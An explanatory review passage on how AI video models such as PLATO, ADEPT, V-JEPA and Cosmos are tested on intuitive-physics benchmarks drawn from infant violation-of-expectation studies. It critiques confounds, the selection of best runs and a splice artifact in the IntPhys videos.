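The 28-hour figure covers only the predictor. The perception network had learned from the frames of all 300,000 videos, and every frame came with perfect masks, which infants do not receive. Piloto and colleagues say that their videos are too limited and artificial for a direct comparison with infants' experience, and they do not offer PLATO as a model of how children acquire these concepts.

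All the objects in the tests also appear in the training videos. Piloto and colleagues chose not to hold any back, because learning how arbitrary new shapes move would be a research programme of its own, and giving new shapes familiar movements would be a superficial test. To see how far PLATO's learning extended, they used videos that another laboratory had made to test a model called ADEPT (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019, *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*). The videos include rabbits and bowling pins, which PLATO had never seen, and a screen that rotates up as well as down.

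Without further training, PLATO was right on 76.5% of the pairs in which a ball ends up on one side or the other of a wall. On two versions of Baillargeon's rotating screen, it scored 97% and 79%. These results are the best evidence that PLATO learned something that applies beyond its training scenes. However, they cover only three of the eight kinds of event in the ADEPT videos, because PLATO needs masks in a consistent order. For two of the three, Piloto and colleagues had to order the masks with a procedure written for that event.

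The result for the rotating screen is open to the objection that Rivera and colleagues raised about infants. The impossible event has more movement, which could easily raise a model's prediction error. Smith and colleagues' results make this a real worry. One of their comparison networks, which had no explicit representation of objects, scored 84% on the longer version of the screen event, higher than ADEPT itself. The same network was no better than chance when an object vanished behind a screen (50%) or ended up on the wrong side of a wall (44%). Researchers could test the model without object codes on the same videos to find out how much of PLATO's 97% is due to movement.

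The PLATO study supports the claim that a network can learn from ordinary scenes to detect violations it has never seen, provided that something else has already divided the scene into objects and tracked them. Piloto and colleagues call the masks and the tracking "privileged information". They say the next step is to learn without them, and point to other networks that had begun to find objects in raw video. This is a major limitation for the debate about infants, because much of that debate is about whether a baby keeps a hidden object in mind at all. PLATO's designers reserved a place in memory for each object for the whole video, so the predictor only had to learn how to use it.

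### Cups with and without a bottom

The InfLevel team gave its models no such help. In *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI*, Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022) tested ten network architectures developed for video understanding. The team, which included Baillargeon, came from AI2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, and the University of Illinois. They filmed real events in an infant laboratory and made a second set of videos in a simulator.

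The events test three principles. For continuity, someone covers an object and later lifts the cover, and the object is either still there or gone. For solidity, the cover slides sideways and should take the object with it. In the impossible event the object stays behind, as though the object had passed through the back of the cover. For gravity, someone drops an object such as a pen into a cup or tube. The object should stay inside if the container has a bottom and fall through if it doesn't. The impossible events show the reverse.

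The filming was careful enough that the videos in a pair differ visibly only in lighting. AI2 bars researchers from training a model on any of the videos, even slightly, because the score would then reflect what the model can learn rather than what it already understands. Adults score close to 100%.

Networks built for tasks such as recognizing the action in a clip don't necessarily predict what comes next, so they may have no prediction error to measure. Weihs and Kembhavi, in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, explain that the team instead measured how anomalous each video was, given the kinds of video the model had seen before. Videos of pens being dropped into bottomless cups are rare, so the possible events were probably almost as unfamiliar to the networks as the impossible ones. The measure therefore cannot easily separate a response to novelty from a response to a violation of physics.

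Across 60 experiments with different networks, training methods and measures, scores were at or near chance on all three principles. For some networks, the impossible event often scored as less surprising than the possible one. For example, Weihs and Kembhavi say a dropped pen that floats could be less surprising to a model than one that falls. They conclude that current models lack physical knowledge that infants have, and warn that a model driving a car might not account for the fact that the car cannot go through a brick wall.

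The floating pen result might be explained by lower prediction error on still scenes, since a pen that does not move is easy to predict. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports a later result that fits this explanation. DINO-world, a video model, had 0% accuracy on collisions in GRASP, a benchmark of simulated scenes. A model that could not distinguish possible from impossible videos would score about 50%, but DINO-world's prediction error was lower for the impossible video every time. In GRASP's impossible collisions, an object stays still when another hits it. The possible collisions have more movement, which may have raised the model's error.

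### When a failure might be a failure of memory

A network could have learned that unsupported objects fall and still score 50% on InfLevel's gravity test. The test event shows a pen either staying in a cup or falling through it, but only an earlier clip shows whether the cup has a bottom. A network that doesn't retain information from that clip can't tell which outcome is possible. If it rates falling as less surprising, it will be right about every cup without a bottom and wrong about every cup with one. The solidity test also depends on an earlier clip that shows the objects.

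Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, explain that both tests are impossible without that clip, and that InfLevel requires more memory than the models they tested had. Their model, V-JEPA, did better than untrained networks on InfLevel's continuity events but not on its gravity or solidity events. In GRASP, it did better than untrained networks on gravity but showed no reliable gain on solidity. These results support limited memory as the explanation for V-JEPA's failure on gravity in InfLevel, and more weakly for its failure on solidity.

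Limited memory is a less convincing explanation for the near-chance continuity scores in 2022, because that test needs no separate clip. But a network still has to retain information about the object while the cover hides it, and the anomaly measure has to detect what the network has learned. AI2 advises caution about high scores, because a model might achieve them with a simple heuristic, but treats low scores as a sign of a "fundamental failure" to represent physical principles. Infant researchers have learned to be just as careful when interpreting failures, such as those of the two-year-olds at the four doors.

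One remedy is to remove the extra demand, as Mash and colleagues did when they let those children see where the ball stopped. A test like InfLevel could keep the bottom of the cup in view so that a network would not have to remember it. A score of 50% would then more likely reflect ignorance of gravity. Researchers could also check whether a network's scores depend on which cup the earlier clip showed. If they don't, the clip has had no effect, and the test cannot measure the network's knowledge of gravity.

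Memory still limits such tests in 2026. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) compares fourteen models that continue a video from its opening frames. Two of the test items have 90 frames, and in at least one case the model can't take in the first 33. If an object goes behind a screen during those frames, the model gets no footage of it being hidden. The paper reports this gap, so readers can discount those items.

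### Matching people's ratings of surprise

Smith and colleagues built much more into ADEPT than DeepMind built into PLATO. A perception network turns each object into a rough ellipsoid and each screen into a thin slab, and a ready-made physics engine then works out how they should move. ADEPT keeps many guesses about the state of the scene at once and drops those that fit badly with each new frame. It also allows a small chance that an object appears, vanishes or changes speed for no reason. Without this allowance, one impossible event could leave it with no workable guess. Its surprise at a frame is

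surprise = −log p(frame | earlier frames)

and the score for a video is the surprise at its most surprising moment.

Across eight kinds of event, most based on infant experiments, ADEPT gave the impossible video a higher surprise score than the possible one in 79% of comparisons on average. The best of the three comparison networks did so in 63%. Smith and colleagues also asked 60 adults to rate their surprise at 64 of the videos on a scale from 0 to 100. ADEPT separated impossible from possible videos about as well as the adults did for six of the eight kinds of event.

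ADEPT fell short of them when a ball ended up on the wrong side of a wall. It could locate the ball correctly and still register no surprise, because it compared the expected and observed positions by distance alone. The ball was only slightly further along than expected, so ADEPT treated the difference as a small error of perception. A model can therefore contain a physics engine in which walls are solid and still fail to detect that a ball has gone through one. This is another case of competence without performance, and here researchers could find the cause by looking inside the model.

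Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues (2023), whose team also included Baillargeon, followed infant research more closely in *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories*. They sorted 25,000 pairs of simulated videos into support, occlusion, containment, collision and barrier events. Each video has labels for relevant features, such as an object's height, and for rules, such as whether the object is taller than the container. Their model, OFPR-Net, learns to estimate the features from video and uses the rules to predict the outcome, for example that the object will stick out of the top of the container.

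OFPR-Net then compares its prediction with the true outcome, which the dataset supplies, so the model never has to recognize how the event ended. It was right on 75% of pairs, compared with 83% for adults. It did better than adults on occlusion (91% to 84%) but scored only 53% on collisions, because it estimated speeds badly. Dasgupta and colleagues say they supplied the outcome to measure how well the model forms expectations, without counting mistakes in recognizing the ending. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes the comparison with people uneven.

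Dasgupta and colleagues' baseline network, which had no features or rules, scored exactly 50%. They trained it to label videos as expected or surprising but showed it only expected ones, so it learned to call everything expected. Almost any network would do the same under that training, so the score is weak evidence for their conclusion that learning directly from video will not work on such tasks.

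Dasgupta and colleagues also trained OFPR-Net only on impossible videos. It then did better than chance at rating the possible videos as surprising. They see this as a sign that the model can learn causal relationships in any physical world. The result also shows that nothing in the model favours real physics, so its score reflects the regularities in its training labels. If infants are born expecting objects to be solid, as some psychologists hold, a world without solid objects should be harder for them to learn than ours.

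### What each model had before the test

The scores below come from different tests, so they do not rank the models.

| Model | What its designers supplied | What it had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | Object masks, tracking and camera position | Object codes and how objects move | 66–89%, depending on the concept |
| ADEPT | A physics engine and two basic kinds of shape | How to recognize rough shapes and positions | 79% on average |
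| OFPR-Net | Labels for features and rules in training, and the true outcome in the test | How to estimate features and apply rules | 75% on average |
| The InfLevel networks | Nothing specific to physics | Whatever helped with their original tasks | At or near chance |

Later results count against the general claim that a model must start with objects or rules, which results like these seemed to support in 2022. *Back to the Features* reports that Cosmos, Nvidia's family of general video models, scores between 98% and 100% on all three IntPhys concepts. On GRASP, the smaller Cosmos model scores 100% on whether objects need support but 56% on collisions, so success without built-in objects is still uneven.

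PLATO and the InfLevel networks differ in too many ways for the two studies to show which advantage mattered. Unlike the InfLevel networks, PLATO had masks, practice at prediction, training videos in the same style as its main tests, and a measure of surprise that suited it. Running PLATO on InfLevel would help, and the simulated half of that benchmark could in principle supply the masks. DeepMind released its test videos, but Piloto and colleagues describe their code for PLATO as unsuitable for use outside the company.

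## The claim that V-JEPA understands intuitive physics

Meta's V-JEPA learns from ordinary video and has no component for representing objects, whereas PLATO learned from objects that a simulator had already outlined and tracked. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for impossible events than for matched possible ones. They concluded that V-JEPA understands intuitive physics, and that a learner needs no innate knowledge of objects to do so. Their results clearly show that the network can tell the two videos apart in many pairs, but the two larger conclusions need other kinds of evidence.

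### Predicting a code instead of pixels

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a network that predicts a learned representation of the missing part of a video rather than its pixels. Predicting pixels would require the network to account for unpredictable details, such as the motion of every leaf on a tree.

An encoder turns small pieces of video, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, into lists of numbers. During training, the software hides large blocks of a clip that lasts up to three seconds. The encoder processes what remains visible, and a predictor estimates the code for the hidden blocks. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip and supplies the code that the predictor should have produced. Training reduces the difference between the two:

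training error = ‖predictor(encoder(visible part)) − target code(hidden part)‖

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. An encoder could bring this error to zero by giving every clip the same code. To discourage that, the designers set the target encoder's settings to a running average of the first encoder's past settings instead of training it directly, so the target changes slowly.

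Since the code never has to reproduce the pixels, the encoder can omit the leaves and keep the cars. Garrido's team suspected that such a code would also come to reflect how objects behave.

### Average and maximum surprise

To test a trained network, Garrido and colleagues slide a short window along the video, usually 16 frames long. The network receives the first C frames in the window and predicts the code for the remaining M. The surprise at time t is the prediction error:

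S(t) = ‖predictor(encoder(first C frames)) − target code(next M frames)‖

average surprise = mean of S(t) over the video

maximum surprise = largest S(t) in the video

"Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos" uses average surprise to compare the two videos in a pair, and maximum surprise to judge a video by itself. Its results for object permanence in IntPhys show why. The average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and the mean difference within a pair was 0.0078, or about 1.4%. The standard deviation among possible videos was 0.016, twice that difference, because some scenes are harder to predict. Comparing matched videos cancels out that variation. The maximum depends only on the most surprising moment, so the difficulty of the rest of the scene matters less.

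A high error can also mean that the next event was unpredictable. For instance, the error spikes when an object enters the picture, although this breaks no physical rule. In Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025), the neuroscientist Karl Friston said that V-JEPA lacks "a proper encoding of uncertainty". ADEPT, by contrast, calculated how probable each frame was. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues could filter out many spikes from physically possible events by computing surprise with several values of C and keeping the lowest result.

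### The scores and what they leave out

The largest version of V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs (95% confidence interval 95–99%), 66% of GRASP pairs (64–68%) and 62% of InfLevel pairs (60–63%). On the private IntPhys test set, whose answers the team could not see, it was wrong in fewer than 0.3% of pairs for each of the three properties.

Those intervals come from one trained network, so they do not reflect variation between training runs. To score each property, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks of the same design with random settings. The table lists the properties on which training made a significant difference.

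| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA, mean of 5 runs | Untrained, mean of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: object permanence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys: continuity | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys: shape constancy | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP: support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP: gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP: object permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP: continuity | 65% | 55% |
| GRASP: inertia | 62% | 54% |
| InfLevel: object permanence | 72% | 53% |

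InfLevel calls its object-permanence test a test of continuity. On the IntPhys properties, the five runs' scores had a standard deviation of six to eight points. *Back to the Features*, from another Meta team, followed the same protocol with slightly different V-JEPA networks and got 89% and 92% on IntPhys.

V-JEPA had no significant advantage over untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it handles properties of single objects better than interactions between objects, which may be rare in its training videos or too fast for its frame rate. This explanation fits the results for solidity and collision, but not for colour constancy, which concerns a single object, or for support, which involves two objects and was V-JEPA's best result in GRASP.

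### What an untrained network can score

An untrained network scored 58% on GRASP's support test. It had learned nothing about gravity or platforms, so something else must explain the score. Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) designed *GRASP* for asking language models whether single videos were plausible, and they matched its videos less strictly than those in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues warn that untrained networks could pick up on irrelevant features.

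The spread of the untrained networks' scores is more informative than their average. Random guessing on the support test's 128 pairs would give a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the networks' scores had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. Many of these networks must have consistently favoured one kind of video, some favouring the right answer and others the wrong one. On IntPhys, each property had just 60 pairs, but the standard deviation was only about one point because the matched sets of four largely cancel out such preferences.

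Trained networks can also lean one way, often more strongly. On one of GRASP's object-permanence tests, *Back to the Features* reports 0% for a Cosmos model and 100% for DINO-Foresight, a predictor trained only on driving videos. The two V-JEPA networks scored 27% and 76%. For the Cosmos model to score 0%, as DINO-world did on collisions, something other than the violation must have made the possible video consistently harder to predict. The same factor could presumably help another network reach 100%. The paper treats all three benchmarks as a "sanity check" for this kind of model, partly because their scenes differ so much from the training videos.

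The untrained control also showed that one improvement was misleading. Because V-JEPA cannot retain the earlier clip of the cup, Garrido and colleagues relabelled InfLevel's gravity videos as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's scores rose significantly, but so did those of the untrained networks. A pen that falls through the cup bounces on the table, which is harder to predict than a pen that stays put, so the "impossible" video now had the higher error for a reason unrelated to cups. Garrido and colleagues therefore give this result little weight.

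Comparing a trained network with untrained ones is a weaker control than removing the box in the rotating-screen experiment. The infants who saw no box had the same perceptual abilities and experience as those who did, but an untrained network has much cruder perception than a trained one and may miss a low-level confound that the trained one detects. A closer equivalent would be to show the trained network the same movements in a scene where they are physically possible.

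### Choosing the context length after seeing the scores

Garrido and colleagues tried five context lengths and reported the one that worked best for each property. An infant researcher who chose the time window for each experiment this way would be criticized for it. On a test with 128 pairs, the best of five independent random guessers would score about 55% on average. Results from the five context lengths are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it could account for part of the untrained networks' scores on GRASP. Those scores were selected the same way, so V-JEPA's lead over the untrained networks is a fairer measure than its distance from 50%.

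The team reported the best score V-JEPA could reach with any setting, as a sign of whether the network has the necessary information at all. They explain that V-JEPA had no training on the task, so nothing indicates in advance which setting suits it. GRASP and InfLevel have no separate videos for choosing settings, and holding back some of their videos would not help much because scenes that test the same property look alike. The team also acknowledges that nobody tells infants which property an experiment is testing.

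When Garrido and colleagues used a context of two frames for every property and benchmark, V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly. The choice of context length matters even less on IntPhys, where keeping the smallest surprise makes that choice unnecessary and the private test set confirmed the result. Context length affected scores most on GRASP. The team has released the results for every property and length, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

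The success of such a short context also affects what "object permanence" means here. From two frames, the network predicts the next 14, or about two seconds of an IntPhys video. It can predict that a ball visible in those two frames will still be there after a screen has covered and uncovered it, but it has no record of a ball that is already hidden. Garrido and colleagues suspect that predicting across the time the ball is hidden is easier for V-JEPA than remembering what went behind the screen. An infant who has watched a toy disappear has to remember it, so "object permanence" may refer to different abilities in infants and in V-JEPA.

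### Asking some models in words

Garrido and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. These models do not predict video, so they have no surprise score. Instead, the researchers gave each model both videos and asked in writing which one broke the laws of physics. Both models scored only slightly above untrained networks.

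The researchers subtracted V-JEPA's prediction error on one video from its error on the other, so the model never had to understand a question, compare two videos or choose an answer. The language models had to do all of this themselves. Gemini also declined to choose in about 10–15% of cases, for example by answering that both videos were plausible, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 12% of the time, an overall score of 50% means it was right in 57% of the pairs it answered. Garrido and colleagues add that some commercial models, including Gemini, reduce video to one frame per second, which could remove a brief violation.

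The failure may come from the demands of the task, as with the toddlers at the four doors. Qwen's internal probabilities are some evidence against this, because they were usually close to 50% for each video and so showed no strong preference that was missing from its written answers. But those probabilities are still a response to a question in words. GRASP's first level tests whether a model can identify shapes, colours and directions of movement, because a model that cannot report which way a ball rolls cannot be expected to judge its path. Running that level on the same models would help to separate trouble with seeing or language from ignorance of physics.

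VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, is a better comparison because Garrido and colleagues scored it on prediction error too. It did little better than untrained networks, and Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's advantage to predicting in a learned code. However, the two networks were also trained on different videos. Cosmos, which scored nearly perfectly on IntPhys, predicts in a code designed to reproduce pixels. Predicting in an abstract code like V-JEPA's is therefore not the only way to pass that test, a possibility Garrido and colleagues had allowed for.

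Even for a single network, prediction error is only one measure. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the network's internal layers. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues applied probes to every layer of VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* did something similar with the MVP pairs. For V-JEPA 2, the probe was right about both videos in 52% of pairs a quarter of the way through the network and 86% at the last layer. Probe accuracy also rose in VideoMAE networks, though less, so a poor surprise score does not show that a network contains no information about physics. But a probe learns from labelled examples and may learn the benchmark's shortcuts along with the physics.

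### From telling videos apart to understanding a principle

V-JEPA's results on the private test set leave little doubt that it can distinguish possible from impossible videos in IntPhys pairs. To show that it understands object permanence, researchers would also need to show that the violation itself raises the model's prediction error, across different scenes and without a matched video for comparison.

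V-JEPA does much worse without the matched video. The table shows error rates on the private IntPhys test set. For single videos, the error rate is the chance that an impossible video gets a lower maximum surprise than a possible one drawn from the whole set. Guessing gives 50%. The human figures use plausibility ratings in the same way.

| Property | V-JEPA, matched pairs | V-JEPA, single videos | People, single videos |
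|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 19% | 24% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 22% | 26% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 30% | 38% |

The largest V-JEPA still did slightly better than people, which is impressive, but its error rate for broken paths behind a screen was 44%. The smaller version's error rates were 40–42% on all three properties. The near-perfect scores on matched pairs therefore depend heavily on the subtraction.

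Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tested a lean explanation for the result. An object that vanishes or jumps also moves in a way that is rare in natural video, and this alone could raise V-JEPA's error. They mirrored clips from left to right, turned them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the general statistics of movement, but only mirroring always preserves the physics. With GRASP clips, the error rose for upside-down and reversed versions but not for mirrored ones, as expected if the network is sensitive to gravity and inertia. With IntPhys clips, the error rose for the mirrored versions instead. Knowledge of physics can hardly explain that increase, and unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause because Garrido and colleagues' training procedure included mirrored clips.

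A stronger test changes the scene so that the possible event becomes impossible, much like the puppet experiment in which adding a third item reversed what infants looked at. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) ran such a test on V-JEPA 2 in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Prediction error should be higher for the sphere that keeps falling when there is a platform, and for the sphere that stops when there is an opening.

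Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Testing only the opening would have suggested that the model knows unsupported objects fall, but testing only the platform would have produced the opposite of the result expected from a model that understands solidity. When Hristov and colleagues used a single error threshold to classify videos as impossible, the classifications were right 81% of the time above the opening and 27% above the platform. About 69% of the possible videos were wrongly flagged as impossible.

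Movement alone doesn't explain this, since the ending with less movement had the higher error. In a separate set of videos, repeating a single frame also tended to raise V-JEPA 2's error. The experiment is limited because all the scenes come from one simulated family, and the platform and the opening differ in shadows and in what they hide. It also tested V-JEPA 2, so the results may not carry over to the original network. Using scenes from IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark, Hristov and colleagues found that a probe could separate possible from impossible events in V-JEPA 2's code slightly better than chance, at 58%. V-JEPA 2 may thus contain some relevant information that its prediction error does not reliably reflect.

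### The argument against innate core knowledge

According to the core knowledge hypothesis, which Spelke and others developed, humans have innate or very early systems for representing objects, numbers and other basic features of the world. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA challenges the idea that such knowledge has to be built in. If a general learning method can acquire intuitive physics from video, then acquiring it does not require innate knowledge of objects.

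The logic is sound, but it depends on what V-JEPA has acquired. Solidity is central to the infant evidence, including the experiments with the rotating screen and with the ball and shelf, but V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity in either benchmark that tests it. For the argument to cover core knowledge of objects, a network without built-in objects would also have to pass well-controlled tests of solidity. For now, the argument applies best to picking out videos in which an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps.

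The amount of video V-JEPA needs is not the main obstacle. When Garrido and colleagues trained it on only 128 hours of instructional videos, it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. A two-and-a-half-month-old baby who has been awake eight hours a day has had about 600 hours of experience. But to keep the total amount of training constant, they repeated the 128 hours about 2,000 times, so the network processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The videos also show scenes that adults chose to film, and Garrido and colleagues say that researchers should train models on recordings of what infants actually see.

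The kind of video mattered more than the quantity. V-JEPA scored close to chance after training only on Something-Something v2, a set of about 200,000 short clips of actions such as throwing or uncovering an object. This is surprising, because those clips seem closer to the infant displays than cooking lessons do. A shortage of video can't fully explain the result, since the clips would total more than 160 hours even at three seconds each. DINO-world scored 79% on IntPhys after training its predictor on the same set, but its encoder had already learned from a large collection of still images. A network's starting state may therefore affect what it learns from video. Defenders of core knowledge make a similar claim about infants, although DINO-world's starting state was learned rather than innate.

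Even complete success by V-JEPA would show only that intuitive physics can be learned, and infants might still be born with some of it. The cognitive scientist Micha Heilbron made this more modest claim to Quanta Magazine, calling it compelling "that it's learnable in the first place". Infants' own early success is compatible with both rapid learning and unlearned abilities, according to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can see and move soon after birth.

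Newly hatched chicks provide more direct evidence because researchers can control almost everything the chicks see. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* reports that these chicks already respond to whether a screen could hide a particular object. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, two-day-old chicks pass some tests with completely hidden objects but have more trouble using the direction a ball was moving to work out where it stopped. V-JEPA's success does not count against the idea that chicks hatch with some expectations about objects, because a network can learn from video what an animal has from the start.

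## Later tests of V-JEPA with harder scenes, infants' own video and localized surprise

V-JEPA got its near-perfect score on short videos of plain shapes. In 2025, several of the same Meta researchers published a harder test, on which V-JEPA did little better than guessing. In 2026, another team, also mostly at Meta, found a fault in the earlier videos that casts doubt on the near-perfect score.

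### Longer occlusions and moving cameras

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,416 realistic videos, each about ten seconds long. It tests whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their shape, move along connected paths and not pass through one another. In every video, part of the scene is out of view for a while, either because an object blocks it or because the camera turns away and back. These hidden periods tend to be longer than in earlier benchmarks, so a model has to remember more.

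The videos again come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path and should continue straight unless it hits a brick. A straight roll is therefore impossible in the pair with a brick but possible in the pair without one. V-JEPA 2 failed a test of this kind, in which Hristov and colleagues dropped a sphere towards a platform or an opening.

The main set has 1,012 videos with published answers. Meta released another 344 videos without answers as a held-out set. The remaining 60 are for calibration.

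| Model | Old IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | – | 52.3% | 49.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

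The first four models predict video, and Bordes and colleagues compared their surprise scores within matched pairs. On the held-out set, V-JEPA was right on 94 of 172 pairs (54.7%) and V-JEPA 2 on 97 (56.4%). Random guessing would score between 42.5% and 57.5% about 95% of the time, so neither result is reliably above chance.

People and language models had the harder task of judging one video at a time. Each human score is a majority vote among three raters, which gave people an advantage. If the raters' mistakes were independent, a single rater would be right about 89% of the time on the main set and 83% on the held-out set, still far above every model in the table.

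### A cut in the old videos

Part of the original 98% may have had nothing to do with physics, so the drop to 55% may overstate the loss of ability. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found that the impossible videos in the old IntPhys contain a faint trace of how Riochet and colleagues made them.

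Each impossible video joins the beginning of one possible video to the end of another. The image noise in the two recordings differs by one or two brightness levels out of 255, so it switches at the join, and only impossible videos have a join. When a screen hides the change in the scene, the noise can switch seconds before the screen drops and reveals anything odd.

To show how much this reveals, Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector. It finds the frame where the two videos in a pair first differ, and picks the one whose still background changes more at that frame. It does not model objects or motion, but it was right on 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

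They then removed the switch by copying pixels between the matched videos wherever the brightness differed by no more than three levels. On the repaired videos, V-JEPA 2's score fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, the newer V-JEPA 2.1's from 92.4% to 64.6%, and that of their own model, AVJ-WM, from 99.4% to 70.8%. They did not retest the original V-JEPA, which had scored 98.3%, so its score on the repaired videos is unknown.

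The sets of four cancel a preference for any beginning or ending, but not a feature that both impossible videos share. The control with untrained networks did not reveal the fault either. Those networks scored about 51%, presumably because they were too crude to detect the noise, which a trained network may detect. The fault may also have improved V-JEPA's results on single videos, because Garrido and colleagues used the most surprising moment in each video and AVJ-WM's prediction error jumps at the joins.

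V-JEPA 2 still showed some sensitivity to the events after the repair. It scored 83% on continuity and 72% on object permanence, but only 53% on whether objects keep their shape. Guessing on this many pairs would give between 48.8% and 51.2%.

### Narrow ability or short memory

Two explanations remain for the gap between about 70% on the repaired videos and about 55% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA's expectations may apply only to simple scenes, or they may apply widely but need more memory than the network has.

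V-JEPA scored 52% on the easy part of the main set, which has bright shapes and simple surroundings, and 57% on the hard part. V-JEPA 2 scored 54% and 59%. Both models also tended to do slightly better with a moving camera than with a fixed one. The easy part is small, but these results don't support the idea that realistic scenery causes the models' low scores.

Bordes and colleagues consider memory a notable factor. The predictive models have a short window, so researchers have to skip frames to fit a long occlusion into it. Skipping frames makes movement jerky and harder to predict, but if the frames are close together, the object may disappear before the window begins.

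AVJ-WM offers a partial check, because it can take in 64 seconds of video. Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed it a scene, then 48 seconds of other footage, then the scene again. Its error in predicting four seconds ahead was 8.4% lower when it had seen the scene before. It still scored 49% on IntPhys 2, whose videos last ten seconds. A longer memory is evidently not enough by itself, although remembering what a room looks like may be easier than tracking one small object in it. A more direct test would shorten the occlusions in IntPhys 2 and leave the scenes otherwise unchanged.

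### The best of a dozen runs

Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run in each column of the main set. Reporting the best run can inflate scores in the same way as choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If a model guesses on n items, its score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. The best of 12 independent runs will on average lie 1.63 standard deviations above the middle, so

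expected best score = 50 + 1.63 × 50/√n

The published percentages for the easy part imply 104 videos for the language models (67 out of 104 is 64.42%, for example) and 50 pairs for the predictive models. The formula gives 58.0% for the language models and 61.5% for the predictive models.

| Model | Best score on the easy part | Expected best of 12 guessing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 58.0% |
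| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 51.0% | 58.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| V-JEPA | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 46.0% | 61.5% |
| Cosmos | 46.0% | 61.5% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly beats the score expected from guessing. A dozen guessing runs would produce a score as high as 64.4% about 3% of the time. With four language models in the comparison, the chance that at least one would score that high by guessing is about 10%.

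The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. The predictive models' runs were not, because twelve independent guessers would almost never all score 46% or less on 50 pairs. Either different settings led a model to nearly the same answers, or there were far fewer than 12 runs. Either way, selection would inflate the scores less than calculated. The language models' runs probably weren't independent either, since they included repeats of the same prompt.

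On all 506 pairs in the main set, the best of 12 runs of random guessing would score 53.6% on average. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both scored 53.8%. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, which is too high to explain as the best of 12 guessing runs, but other teams have not matched it. Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose their settings on separate videos and measured 53.8% for a V-JEPA 2 network of the same size. V-JEPA 2's most striking result, 75% on continuity with a moving camera, also looks weaker in their data. The network scored 59% on continuity overall, which guessing could produce with only 120 pairs.

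The held-out scores are easier to interpret because Bordes and colleagues ran each model only once, with the settings that had worked best overall on the main set. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 193 of 344 videos, or 56.1%, just outside the range expected from guessing. The held-out scores are close to the overall scores on the main set, so selecting the best settings probably did not inflate the overall scores much. Selection matters more for the small subsets, which Bordes and colleagues advise readers not to trust too far.

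### Scores in 2026

The newest language models do much better. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. Both models judged single videos, as people did. They scored well above chance but below the estimated 89% for one person working alone.

Models that predict video have not improved in the same way. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 47% in tests by Villar-Corrales and colleagues. *PhiZero* reports 56.3% for a model that turns each video into a sequence of symbols and picks the more probable sequence. In early 2025, V-JEPA's success where language models failed was an argument for learning physics by predicting video in an abstract code, but language models now score higher on IntPhys 2.

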